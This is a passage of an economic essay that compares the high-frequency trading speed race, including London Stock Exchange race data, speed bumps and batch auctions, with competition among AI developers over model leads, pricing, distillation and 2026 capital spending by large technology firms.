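Standard market data could not settle that question because they record only changes to the list of offers. They omit attempts to snipe that arrive too late, so a race looks like an ordinary purchase. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) instead uses every message between traders and the London Stock Exchange, including the exchange's replies to those who failed. Britain's financial regulator used its legal powers to obtain the data, which cover 2.2 billion messages about the country's 350 largest listed companies over 43 trading days in the autumn of 2015.

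Aquilina and colleagues defined a race as at least two participants competing for the same share at the same price, with at least one succeeding and at least one failing. Their messages also had to arrive too close together for the second sender to have been reacting to the first, which usually meant within about 200 microseconds.

By this definition, the 100 largest companies averaged 537 races a day each, roughly one a minute, though half of them had 352 or fewer. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds. In about 4% of races, the loser's message reached the exchange first, but small random delays in the exchange's computers reversed the order. For a typical large company, the day's races lasted a total of 0.043 seconds, yet 22% of the trading in these companies' shares took place during them.

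The average race was worth only about £2, and a fifth of them lost money for the winner. Six firms won 82% of the races and were the first to lose in 87%. They accounted for about 80% of trading against existing offers in races, but had posted only 42% of those offers. Market makers cancelled in time in about one race in ten. In the original model by Budish, Cramton and Shim, the fast firms make the market and mostly snipe one another. In London, the fast firms often sniped slower participants, who were in the position of the slow market maker in the example above.

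The races cost investors 0.42 basis points of all trading, or £42 for every £1 million traded. Aquilina and colleagues calculate that abolishing them would make it 17% cheaper to trade immediately at the prices on offer. The estimated saving depends heavily on what counts as simultaneous. It is 7% with a window of 50 microseconds and 42% with a window of three milliseconds. The longer window includes firms that are fast without being the fastest, but it must also include some traders who were not racing.

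The UK prize was about £60 million a year. Scaling that up by trading volume gives an estimate of about $4.8 billion for the world's stock markets in 2018, with a range of $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion. The estimate assumes that other countries' exchanges resemble London's, and it leaves out bonds, currencies and futures such as the E-Mini. On Odd Lots in March 2026, MacKenzie still put the sums in the single-digit billions.

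The $5 billion is the prize firms compete for, so it is a rough upper limit on the waste, which may be much smaller. If firms spend nearly everything they win on dishes, chips and programmers, most of that money goes on a race that leaves investors no better off. But six firms win four-fifths of the races, and they may keep a good part of the money as profit, which is a transfer from investors rather than waste. The London data cannot show how much firms spend and how much they keep. Either way, the amounts are trivial for an ordinary saver, as Aquilina and colleagues acknowledge. They matter more to large investors, who trade in volume.

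### What slowed the race or redirected it

The race is nearly over on the main American route, where physical limits leave at most a few tens of microseconds to gain. It continues on other routes. Between London and Frankfurt, the microwave links bend south to cross the Channel where it is narrow, which adds around ten microseconds. Two firms applied to build masts as tall as the Eiffel Tower on the Kent coast to send signals straight across, but the local council turned them down in 2017. Microwaves can't cross an ocean, so by 2019 firms appeared to be testing shortwave radio, which bounces off the upper atmosphere, and engineers were studying networks of a hundred or more satellites.

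Financial pressure also slowed the race. CFA Institute's *What Fintech Can Learn from Decline and Reinvention of High-Frequency Trading* (2017) cites Tabb Group, a research firm, as reporting that the revenue of American market makers fell from $7.2 billion in 2009 to $1.1 billion in 2016. Some firms merged, and others began to share the cost of networks. MacKenzie had seen early signs of the decline in 2014, in offices with rows of empty desks. He thought that firms seldom failed through a spectacular accident and more often failed gradually because of their costs, since a market-making program was doing well if it earned a tenth of a cent per share.

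It is less clear that the prize had shrunk. Tabb's figures cover all market making, not just races, and some commentators blamed the fall in revenue on unusually calm markets. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that the British prize was between £51 million and £63 million in every year from 2014 to 2018, and that the global prize rose to about $7 billion in 2020, when the pandemic made trading heavy and volatile. Calm markets therefore probably explain part of the fall in revenue, and rising costs may have done more than a smaller prize to drive firms out.

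Many of the firms that remained turned from speed to prediction. The CFA Institute reports that firms no longer considered speed sufficient and were looking for an advantage in statistical models and machine learning. A better forecast is private information, so a firm that has one doesn't need to trade a microsecond before its rivals. Better forecasts may also do some good if they bring prices closer to what shares are worth.

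Shared infrastructure made some speed advantages impossible to buy. In the Chicago exchange's data centre, the cable to a nearby cage is coiled to make it as long as the cable to a distant one. MacKenzie heard that firms using the new tower had a similar promise, wherever their dishes were placed. Firms therefore don't have to bid for the best spot, but each still has to rent space on the tower, because otherwise a rival that rents it would be faster.

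Exchanges have also experimented with deliberate delays, called speed bumps. IEX, which American regulators approved as a stock exchange in 2016 after much controversy, delays every incoming order by 350 microseconds. It uses that time to update certain offers whose prices are tied to those on other exchanges, so they are no longer stale when the snipers' orders arrive. Because the delay applies to everyone, it does not change whose order arrives first.

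Another design delays only the orders that would accept an existing offer, and lets cancellations straight through. The Chicago Stock Exchange proposed such a rule in 2016, and Cboe, which runs several exchanges, proposed one in 2019. With a 350-microsecond delay, the market maker in the example could be 300 microseconds slower than the snipers and still always cancel its offer in time. But an investor's genuine order has to wait too, and the offer it was meant for may be gone when the delay ends. As of 2021, Aquilina and colleagues saw no broad agreement among regulators on what, if anything, to do.

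### Replacing the queue with an auction

Budish, Cramton and Shim would rather change the rule that rewards the fastest traders. They propose frequent batch auctions, in which an exchange would repeatedly collect orders for, say, a tenth of a second, then match them all at once at a single price.

Suppose the E-Mini jumps 40 milliseconds into the interval, leaving the same stale offer of 1,000 shares at $500.02 when the fund is worth $500.11. The market maker has 60 milliseconds to cancel, which is a long time for a computer. A sniper that responds in one microsecond has no advantage over one that takes 1,000, because the exchange does not process either order until the interval ends.

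Even if the market maker fails to cancel, the snipers cannot buy the shares at $500.02. Several of them want the same 1,000 shares, and arriving first no longer helps, so they have to outbid each other. If one bids $500.05, another will bid $500.06, and so on until the price is close to $500.11. Everyone trades at the same auction price, so the market maker receives about $500.11 for shares it had offered for less, and loses almost nothing.

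When auctions run every tenth of a second, speed still matters just before the deadline. A firm five microseconds faster than its rivals can act alone if news breaks in the five microseconds when it can still respond in time and they cannot. That window is only 1/20,000 of the time between auctions. An advantage that can win $90 at every price jump in continuous trading is therefore worth less than half a cent per jump in the auction, which is too little to justify buying land to gain it.

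MacKenzie points out that the exchange would have to stop publishing its data between auctions, or the race would move to the last millisecond of each interval. He suggests trying batch auctions on a few shares first, since changes to such a fast and complicated system can have unexpected effects. In a letter to the American futures regulator, Budish and colleagues also argued that batching would make sudden small crashes less likely.

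A programmer in Chicago who had thought of the same remedy himself told MacKenzie that "it's never going to happen", because too many people benefit from the present arrangement. Among them are the people who run the exchanges, which sell racks, direct data feeds and fast connections. Auctions would make much of this worthless. In a 2019 working paper, Budish, Robin Lee and John Shim argued that competition between exchanges will not necessarily solve the problem. The first exchange to adopt auctions might attract investors from its rivals, but if the rivals copied it, no exchange would have gained investors and all would have lost the income from selling speed. The fastest trading firms, which are among an exchange's best customers, have no reason to ask for the change either.

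Foreign-exchange markets had tried versions of batching by 2014. MacKenzie attributes this to the power of the big banks in those markets, which were bad at fast trading and had their own reasons to slow it down.

### The case for fast trading

Automated trading made markets cheaper to use. Computers replaced expensive people, and competition between automated traders narrowed the spread, the gap between the prices at which investors can buy and sell. Aquilina and colleagues accept this, but the studies they cite place most of the improvement between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s, before Spread Networks opened its cable in 2010. The savings therefore came largely from replacing people with machines, and they are poor evidence for the value of later speed gains of microseconds.

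A market maker that can cancel quotes faster is at less risk from snipers and can offer a narrower spread, as long as the snipers don't get faster too. If they do, the protection disappears, as in the ten-firm example, where investors pay $90 at any speed.

High-frequency traders also take the blame for other people's failings. In *Flash Boys* (2014), the best-known attack on them, Michael Lewis describes how other traders' bids and offers vanished whenever a Canadian bank tried to accept them at several exchanges at once. MacKenzie noticed that the bank's orders arrived about two milliseconds later at one New Jersey data centre than at another, a gap roughly ten times as long as a direct cable would have needed, so fast traders had plenty of time to see the first order and adjust. He concludes that banks had neglected their customers' orders. But the episode also shows how the race draws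 in outsiders, since even a bank with no interest in sniping had to pay attention to microseconds.

On Odd Lots, MacKenzie contrasted the narrower spreads with the economist Thomas Philippon's finding that the overall cost of financial intermediation was no lower in 2015 than in the 1880s. His measure covers the whole financial system, including fund managers' fees, so it isn't evidence against fast trading in particular. But it does suggest that savings from better technology may not reach the people whose money the system handles.

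*Trading Speed Competition* offers a better theoretical defence. It models a market in which some firms post offers and others look for offers to accept. A trade happens only if both sides are paying attention, so when one side invests in speed, the other side's speed becomes more useful. Neither side counts the benefit to the other, so both may invest too little. If every extra trade is worth as much as the last, this effect usually outweighs the waste of the arms race.

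According to the same paper, extra trades are probably worth less. An investor who last rebalanced their holdings a month ago may gain a lot from doing so today, while one who rebalanced a second ago gains almost nothing from doing it again. When the gain shrinks as trading gets faster, an arms race becomes much more likely. The argument from complementarity is therefore strongest for the step from days to minutes, and very weak for a race that firms win by 5 to 10 microseconds.

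## What a small lead in AI is worth

A trading firm that is a few microseconds faster than its rivals can take all the available profit. In the winner-takes-all account of the AI race, a small lead is similarly important. Data on how long leads last and what customers pay for the best model provide a rough test of that account.

### How far behind the followers are

Most followers trail the leader by months. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, are the easiest to track. In May 2026 Epoch AI reported that the best of them had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January on its capability index. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the gap had widened slightly since October 2025. The gap is wider for some skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity in October 2026, and about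 seven months on questions about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

The four-month figure makes the followers look closer than they are. It measures how long ago a closed model first reached the level of today's best open model, and the best closed models have improved since then. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives an example from June 2026. The open model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on another index, which GPT-5.4 had done 3.4 months earlier, but by then Claude Fable 5 had scored 60. On Epoch AI's index the average gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

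Points can also be converted into time. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so 8 points equals about seven months of progress. The table applies the same rate to public models from five companies in May 2026.

| Company | Model | Score | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 159.4 | |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 156.6 | 2.3 |
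| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | 156.2 | 2.7 |
| Meta | Muse Spark | 155.1 | 3.6 |
| Moonshot (open weights) | Kimi K2.6 | 151.6 | 6.6 |

The order of the top four is uncertain because their margins of error overlap so much, and it keeps changing. According to Globaia, a website that charts Epoch AI's data, the top score has passed from one company to another 12 times since GPT-4's release in March 2023.

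### What customers pay for the newest capability

The cost of a new AI capability falls quickly. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) worked out the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games at different dates. That cost fell 13-fold a year on average, though the rate slowed from 75-fold a year at first to 4.7-fold two years later. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

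Roodman and Bye suggest that the first company to reach a new level can briefly charge a premium, until competition and better technology bring the price down. If the price falls 75-fold a year, work that costs $1 now will cost 24 cents in four months. If the price kept falling at that rate and usage stayed the same, the first four months would bring in about three-quarters of all the money the capability would ever earn. A four-month lead would be well worth having, but the company would soon need another. In practice, the fall slows and lower prices attract more use, so later sales make up a larger share of the total than in this calculation.

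Cheaper AI helps the leaders as well as the followers. OpenAI made both o3 and Luna, so it undercut its own earlier price. Tabarrok (2026) argues in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* that open models are less of a threat than they appear because frontier models are also becoming cheaper to run at any given level of performance.

How fast prices fall depends heavily on how one measures the decline. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates ranging from about threefold to 1,000-fold a year. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) examined the posted prices of 3,208 models over 2025 and 2026. Prices fell by about 10% a year for the same model and by about 52% after adjusting for quality. The price of a completed task stopped falling because reasoning models used more tokens, which cancelled out the lower price per token. Roodman and Bye follow the cheapest model that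 reaches a fixed score. The customers who pay for a lead always want the newest model for their hardest work, so they see much less of that saving.

There is little public evidence on how customers respond to a change of leader, but one comparison gives a rough idea of how decisive a small lead is. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), people who compared answers from GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5 mini preferred GPT-5 about 56% of the time. The two models are 4.4 points apart on the capability index, which is about four months of progress, or roughly the gain from doubling training compute. In the contest model, a firm that outspends its rival two to one wins 56% of the time if the decisiveness r is about 0.35. With the earlier figures of v = 50 and V = 100, rivalry would then raise each firm's spending only from 50 to about 59.

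The value of r could be far higher for purchases than for votes on single answers, because nearly every customer might choose a model that is slightly better on average and costs the same. Something like this may have happened with coding tools. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* describes an informal survey in which fewer than 1% of respondents preferred Google's Gemini, although Google ranks close to the top on the general index. Several engineers at Google DeepMind reportedly threatened to leave if the company made them give up Claude. Customers seem to care more about which model is best at the job they pay for than about a small overall lead.

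Anthropic's growth is hard to reconcile with a winner-take-all market. In 2023, when GPT-4 led the field, Anthropic spent $433 million on compute. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, it spent nearly $10 billion, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Investors funded part of this, but few would have backed a company whose market was already lost. Investors can also become alarmed when followers do well. MacKenzie recalls in the London Review of Books that early in 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek's success with far fewer resources briefly threatened to burst the AI bubble.

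A lead can have value apart from sales. In October 2026 researchers at Epoch AI showed that an open model, GLM-5.3, could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users received the fixes. If closed models reach such abilities six or seven months before open ones, software makers have that long to prepare.

### From a compute gap to a time gap

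Suppose a follower always has a tenth of the leader's compute. If the leader's training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, the leader had as much as the follower has now about 18 months ago:

lag in years = ln(compute gap)/ln(yearly growth) = ln(10)/ln(4.5) = 1.53

Better methods shorten the lag. If methods improve threefold a year and both companies have them, the leader's effective compute grows 13.5-fold a year, and the same tenfold gap amounts to a lag of less than 11 months.

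| Follower's compute | Lag on compute alone | Lag with shared methods |
|---|---|---|
| Half the leader's | 5.5 months | 3.2 months |
| A third | 8.8 months | 5.1 months |
| A tenth | 18.4 months | 10.6 months |
| A hundredth | 36.7 months | 21.2 months |

Secrecy lengthens the lag further. A follower that learns of each new method six months late has methods about 1.7 times less efficient than the leader's. This turns its tenfold gap into an effective 17-fold gap and raises the lag to 13 months.

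Actual followers have done better than this. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, yet Zhipu's GLM-5.3 trails by only six or seven months in cybersecurity. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 less than six months after GPT-5's release, with about an eleventh of the estimated training compute.

*Keeping up with the GPTs* suggests that companies with little compute keep up with the leaders more by copying methods than by inventing better ones faster. They can run fewer experiments, and OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, even after allowing for the cost of living. Copying can be quick. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release, and several companies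 produced reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1. However, a company that copies a method still needs perhaps three months to train its own model, and the leaders can copy from the followers too.

The followers gain most from distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Epoch AI guesses that distillation cuts the compute they need several-fold, but not tenfold. If it narrowed a tenfold compute gap to threefold, the lag would be about five months, close to what the index shows for open models. The index may overstate how good open models are, though, since distilled models can do better on popular tests than in general use. A model can also shrink only so far before its performance suffers. DeepSeek's R1 scored 79.8% on a mathematics competition, and its distilled versions ranged from 72.6% for the largest to 28.9% for the smallest.

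The lag also varies over time. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, describes cycles in which one company jumps ahead with a new kind of model and the others work out how it did so. It finds that with each generation, open models have taken half as long as before to match the first closed model. Their lag behind the leaders could still be steady or growing slightly, because the leaders keep improving their models while others copy the first one.

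### Why a small budget might be enough

In the calculations above, the follower's budget grows as fast as the leader's. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, ask what happens to a developer whose budget never grows. Better chips (1.4-fold a year) and better methods (2.8-fold) still raise its effective compute 3.9-fold a year. The leader benefits from both and increases its spending 3.6-fold a year, so its effective compute grows 14-fold a year. The paper starts both developers at $1,000 and applies the original Chinchilla exponent of 0.155.

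| Years | Leader's budget | Leader's reducible loss | Small developer's reducible loss | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| 3 | $46,000 | 29% | 53% | 24 points |
| 10 | $338 million | 1.7% | 12% | 10 points |
| 20 | $114 trillion | 0.03% | 1.4% | 1.4 points |

The gap peaks after 3.3 years and then shrinks, because the leader has less and less loss left to remove. With the smaller exponent from Kaplan's 2020 paper, the peak comes after about ten years. The leader's budget in year 20 is unrealistically large, roughly the yearly output of the world economy, but Gundlach and colleagues found that slowing or stopping the growth in spending after five years made little difference to the gap.

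In this model the small developer never closes the gap with the leader, measured in years. After ten years it matches what the leader had almost five years earlier, and after 20 years it is nearly ten years behind. The paper claims, however, that being behind matters less and less.

People who only want to run a model catch up much sooner. Gundlach and colleagues assume that a fixed budget can run a model nine times larger each year. A model ten times larger corresponds to 100 times the training compute, because the best amount of training text also grows, so users can soon afford to run the best model available. The evidence partly supports this. Models sold for 50 cents to $1 per million tokens had come very close to the best models on a broad exam-style test, but when the researchers grouped models by size, as a rough stand-in for training compute, the gap seemed constant or growing.

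Their argument assumes that only a limited number of abilities help to predict human text. They concede that reinforcement learning and machine-generated data may teach models skills with no such limit, and that in competitive settings a tiny difference in ability can decide who wins. They also assume that everyone gets the new methods, which is less realistic now that leading developers keep many of theirs secret.

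*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same group, narrows the claim. It proves that the gap always closes on any measure with a maximum, such as a percentage score. On a measure without one, the gap closes only if performance grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. Altman's single logarithm grows faster than that. If each tenfold increase in compute adds 15 points to the capability index, a leader that raises its budget 3.6-fold a year extends its lead over the fixed-budget developer by about 8 points a year.

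Fogelson and colleagues give the example of two software engineers. One checks an AI agent's code every few hours and wants each piece to be correct. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so a cheap model will eventually suit this engineer as well as an expensive one. The other wants the agent to work alone for as long as possible, and will always gain from a better model. People who play chess against computers are already in the first engineer's position, because any cheap phone can now beat the world champion.

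The value of a lead therefore depends on which kind of customer brings in more money, which is why Fogelson and colleagues call revenue a "singularly important" measure. They also describe a case that fits the winner-takes-all view. If a contract always goes to the best model, the leader wins it however small the gap becomes.

### What could make a lead last

The leader's revenue can pay for a growing advantage in compute. If the leader's compute grew fourfold a year and the follower's threefold, the ratio between them would grow by a third each year. If they had started level, the leader would have about ten times as much compute after eight years. So far, however, a challenger's spending has been growing faster. OpenAI spent more on compute than Anthropic in 2025, but Epoch AI finds that Anthropic's spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold.

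User data could have a similar effect, because a company with many customers can see where its model fails and train it on those cases. But the advantage doesn't seem decisive. Google has enormous amounts of data and almost as many AI chips as Microsoft and Amazon combined, according to Second Thoughts, but it fell behind in coding tools. Rivals also get some of the benefit through distillation. MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from interactions with Claude, far more than the about 4 billion that are enough to distil R1.

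AI-assisted research is the most serious reason to think a small lead could grow. In April 2026 Epoch AI judged the gains from it so far to be "maybe noticeable but not game-changing", and expected that to change within a few years. If a better model let the leader progress 25% faster than its followers, a four-month lead would grow by three months a year, minus whatever the followers gained back by copying. If the faster research kept producing models that sped it up further, followers might never catch up by copying.

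A leader could also slow the copying by keeping its best model for its own researchers or for selected customers. It would then give up sales in the months when the model would earn the most. A company that expects AI to transform research soon might accept that loss, but one that needs this year's revenue to pay for next year's chips could not.

### How far the comparison with trading holds

Rank matters much less in most of the AI market than it does in trading, where a sniper that arrives second gets nothing. The AI companies in second, third and fourth place all have paying customers, and a cheaper model that is good enough can win business from a better one. AI is more like trading when one supplier wins a whole contract, or when models work against each other, as in attacking and defending software.

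The races also differ in what there is to win. Faster trading didn't change the profit from each price jump, but better models can do work that no model could do before, so part of what AI companies spend creates new value. This weakens the argument that the spending is wasteful, but it also makes it harder to say how much is too much. In trading, the prize of roughly $5 billion a year limits how much it makes sense to spend on speed, and nobody knows the equivalent figure for AI. In both races, an advantage expires quickly. AI companies must keep improving their models to keep charging a premium, much as trading firms had to replace their cables with microwave links.

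Outsiders have gained more from AI than from faster trading. Anyone with a science question can now get an answer as good as o3's for a tiny fraction of the price, whereas investors gain nothing when all trading firms get faster. But, as with automated trading, the benefit of the whole technology is a poor guide to what the latest spending adds. Further compute may bring users very little on tasks where cheap models already do nearly everything right. Outsiders also have more to lose from AI, since the trading race cost investors little and never threatened a catastrophe.

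Trading firms' race to send data faster between Chicago and New Jersey is almost over because their links are close to the speed of light. Pretraining loss also has a limit, but reaching it would not end the AI race, because reliability and the length of tasks a model can complete have no known maximum. Shortages of money, chips or electricity could halt the race for a while, but people can relieve them. The comparison with trading is worryingly misleading here because it suggests that the AI race will end on its own.

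It is also much clearer who could change the rules in trading than in AI. An exchange decides how its computer matches orders, and a regulator can require it to change the method. Batch auctions would make a tiny lead nearly worthless without a cap on what firms spend. No single company or regulator controls how customers around the world choose between AI models. Distillation and copying reduce the value of a small lead, but they take months and the leaders can obstruct them. In both industries, some of the businesses best placed to slow the race have a financial reason not to, because exchanges profit from selling speed, and chipmakers and cloud companies from selling compute.

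## What AI companies spend and what limits them

Amazon, Alphabet (Google's owner), Microsoft and Meta pay for a large share of the world's AI compute. Between July and September 2026, their capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips) was $210 billion. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts this at 84% more than a year earlier. The total includes spending on things other than AI, such as Amazon's robots and satellites.

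| | Third quarter of 2026 | Change in a year | Forecast for 2026, made in early 2026 | Forecast for 2026, made in October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | +118% | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | +114% | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | +30% | $140 billion or more (Fitzgerald's estimate) | $170 billion |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | +80% | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
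| All four | $210.2 billion | +84% | $640 billion or more | $720–740 billion |

The companies have so far described their 2027 spending only in general terms. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more", Alphabet expects its spending to "increase significantly", and Microsoft has forecast growth for its financial year ending in June 2027. Fitzgerald thinks a combined $1 trillion is likely in 2027, about 37% above the middle of the 2026 range, unless the industry deliberately slows down.

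Accounting rules affect these totals. A finance lease, which works much like buying an asset on credit, counts as capital expenditure, but an operating lease, which works like ordinary rent, does not. In July 2026 Microsoft began to assume that its data centres would last 25 years instead of 15. A 15-year lease covers the whole life of a building that lasts 15 years but only 60% of one that lasts 25, so more of Microsoft's future leases will count as operating leases. The change lowered its forecast for 2026 capital expenditure to $175 billion, although its plans were the same. The later cut to $170 billion came from delays. Meta owns only 20% of data centre projects in Louisiana and Texas that should cost $41 billion, and will start paying rent on them in 2028 and 2029.

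Companies have also promised to spend far more than they have already spent. Alphabet's quarterly filing lists $924 billion of commitments to buy chips, servers, electricity and other things (Rijo, 2026, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*). It also lists $130.5 billion of data centre and energy leases that have not started, and $98.5 billion of guarantees for other companies' data centres and power equipment. The guarantees cost Alphabet nothing unless those companies' tenants fail to pay.

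### Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 12 times as much as a year earlier, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). Quarter-over-quarter revenue growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. The company had an operating loss of $567 million and a net loss of $23.3 billion. Most of the net loss was an accounting charge on convertible notes, which are loans that lenders can exchange for shares.

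Anthropic has also committed to about $895 billion of future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure. That equals 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. Herrera (2026) reports in *Microsoft’s cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending* that the total includes at least $44.9 billion for Microsoft's compute by May 2033, which Anthropic must pay whether or not it uses the compute.

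Altman wrote on X in November 2025 that OpenAI expected to end that year with revenue running at more than $20 billion a year. He put its commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years, an average of $175 billion a year, or nearly nine times that revenue. Microsoft owns part of OpenAI, so its accounts give an indirect view of OpenAI's losses. Its *FY27 Q1* results include a $0.2 billion gain from the investment, compared with a $3.1 billion loss a year earlier. The value of a stake can also change when a company raises new money, so the gain doesn't show that OpenAI has become profitable.

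### The reasons executives give

On Alphabet's July 2024 earnings call, chief executive Sundar Pichai said that "the risk of underinvesting is dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting". He argued that Google could find other uses for any surplus equipment. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg said on the Access podcast in September 2025 that misspending "a couple of hundred billion dollars" would be very unfortunate, but that investing too little was the higher risk.

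Whether a company should build extra capacity depends on how much it can recover if it builds too much. Suppose it is considering spending $50 billion. If it builds and customers do not come, it can use some of the capacity later and loses only $20 billion. If it does not build and customers do come, it misses $60 billion of profit. Building is then worthwhile if the chance of customers coming is above 25%. If the equipment goes out of date quickly and the loss would be $40 billion, the chance has to be above 40%.

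Pichai's argument is therefore stronger for buildings than for chips. About 65% of Alphabet's spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter went on servers and networking equipment, which generally last six years. Three-quarters of Microsoft's capital spending went on short-lived assets. Surplus capacity would also be harder to use if all four companies had overbuilt at the same time.

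In 2026 executives have mostly talked about customers. Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Transcript*, from a February call, justifies the 2026 budget by customer demand and "growing opportunities". On Amazon's October call, chief executive Andy Jassy called AI a "once in a lifetime opportunity". He also said that Amazon had to invest to keep its leading position, as 鲍 (2026) reports in *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*. But he thinks that six to eight comparable frontier models will coexist within two or three years, and that most businesses will use several of them.

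Pichai was more open about rivalry in July 2026. According to CBINEWS's *Alphabet再上调AI基建支出，股价盘后下跌* (2026), he said Google was putting so much compute into its next model, Gemini 4, because it wanted the model to compete with whatever the frontier was when it came out. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said in October 2025, "We know we're behind. We do need to spend," as quoted by Directions on Microsoft (2025). She probably meant behind customers' demand rather than behind rivals, since she was explaining why shortages would last longer than Microsoft had expected.

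The most dramatic statement of fear is second-hand. In 2024, the investor Gavin Baker said on the podcast Invest Like the Best that Google's co-founder Larry Page had "evidently" told colleagues many times, "I am willing to go bankrupt rather than lose this race." Page has not said this in public, and Baker did not claim to have heard it himself, so the quote is weak evidence of what Page thinks and weaker evidence of what Alphabet will do. Earnings calls have the opposite bias, because executives have good reason to talk to shareholders about customers rather than fear.

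### Rivals or customers?

Companies' actions are better evidence of why they spend than their statements. If customer demand explains the spending, computing time should be expensive and new capacity should sell as soon as it opens. Companies should react to a rival's announcement only if it draws customers away. If they build mainly because they fear one another, they should sooner or later have more capacity than they can sell, so prices should fall and some data centres should stand idle. They should also increase their spending when their rivals do.

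Prices support the demand explanation. Hood told analysts in July that the shortage was visible in the spot market, where companies buy computing equipment at short notice. In October she said Microsoft was getting higher prices than it had expected for the output of high-quality models, according to 格隆汇's *Azure业务猛增48%，微软发布“炸裂”业绩* (2026). Buyers have less reason than sellers to exaggerate scarcity, and two large buyers are paying heavily. Alphabet agreed to rent chips from SpaceX for $920 million a month and warned investors that renting capacity from others would reduce its profit margins for a while. Anthropic mainly blamed its third-quarter operating loss on expensive short-term computing contracts.

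Roodman and Bye measured a steep fall in the cost of a given level of AI. Better models and chips can make each answer cheaper even while an hour of computing time becomes more expensive, so the fall is not evidence of a glut of computing power.

There is also little sign of idle capacity. D'Innocenzio (2026) reports in *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* that Amazon installs an AI chip about every 14 seconds, and that Jassy said "customers are gobbling it up" almost as fast. When Microsoft's engineers freed some capacity in the spring, the company sold it within the quarter. Cloud revenue is growing at all three companies that rent out compute on a large scale, by 39% to $46 billion at Amazon, by 48% to $33.2 billion at Microsoft's Azure and by more than 100% to $30.7 billion at Google.

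Some chips may sit unused for lack of electricity rather than lack of customers. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said on the BG2 podcast in late 2025 that he might have chips in stock that he could not plug in because powered data centres were not ready.

The timing of announcements doesn't clearly show whether the companies are responding to each other. Meta, Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft all raised their 2026 spending forecasts between January and July. They may have been matching their rivals, but a general rise in demand or in component prices would have had the same effect, and Microsoft said component prices had added to its spending. In October, Meta raised the bottom of its range, but Amazon and Alphabet then left their forecasts unchanged and Microsoft lowered its own.

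Customer demand explains most of what the three cloud companies have done in 2026, but some of those customers are also in the race. Microsoft's backlog, the value of contracts it has signed but not yet fulfilled, grew 84% in the year to June, to $678 billion. Without OpenAI, it grew only 25%. The total was about $368 billion a year earlier, so other customers added at most $92 billion of the $310 billion increase, and OpenAI accounts for at least 70% of it. If OpenAI orders compute because it fears Anthropic and Google, then some of Microsoft's customer demand comes from the race itself.

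Microsoft's current sales depend much less on AI labs. Nearly 90% of its cloud revenue in the year to June came from other customers, though this revenue includes office software as well as computing. The backlog stopped growing over the summer and stood at $677 billion in September. New commercial orders were 12% lower than a year before, partly because the earlier figure included one very large order.

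Alphabet's own priorities create part of the shortage. According to StatementDog's *Google (GOOG) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*, a summary and transcript of the July call, managers said that compute goes first to work on artificial general intelligence and then to Search, YouTube and Cloud. This order puts research ahead of this year's paying customers. Google therefore rents chips from SpaceX partly because it keeps so many of its own for research.

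Meta fits the demand explanation worst, because it earns its money from advertising rather than from renting out compute. Meta (2026) reported that its costs rose 68% in a year while revenue rose 26%, which halved its operating margin from 40% to 20%. Legal settlements account for some of the drop (Gerut, 2026, *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*). Meta told investors that its new AI product, Muse, should become profitable once it brings in more revenue and costs less than a tenth as much to run. This suggests that Meta is building for customers it hopes to attract. Its stated aim of "personal superintelligence for everyone" is closer to MacKenzie's second motive, the hope of a qualitative change, than to either explanation tested here.

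### What could stop a company before it chooses to stop

In the contest model, a firm spends until the next dollar no longer pays for itself. A real company may have to stop sooner because it runs out of money or things to buy.

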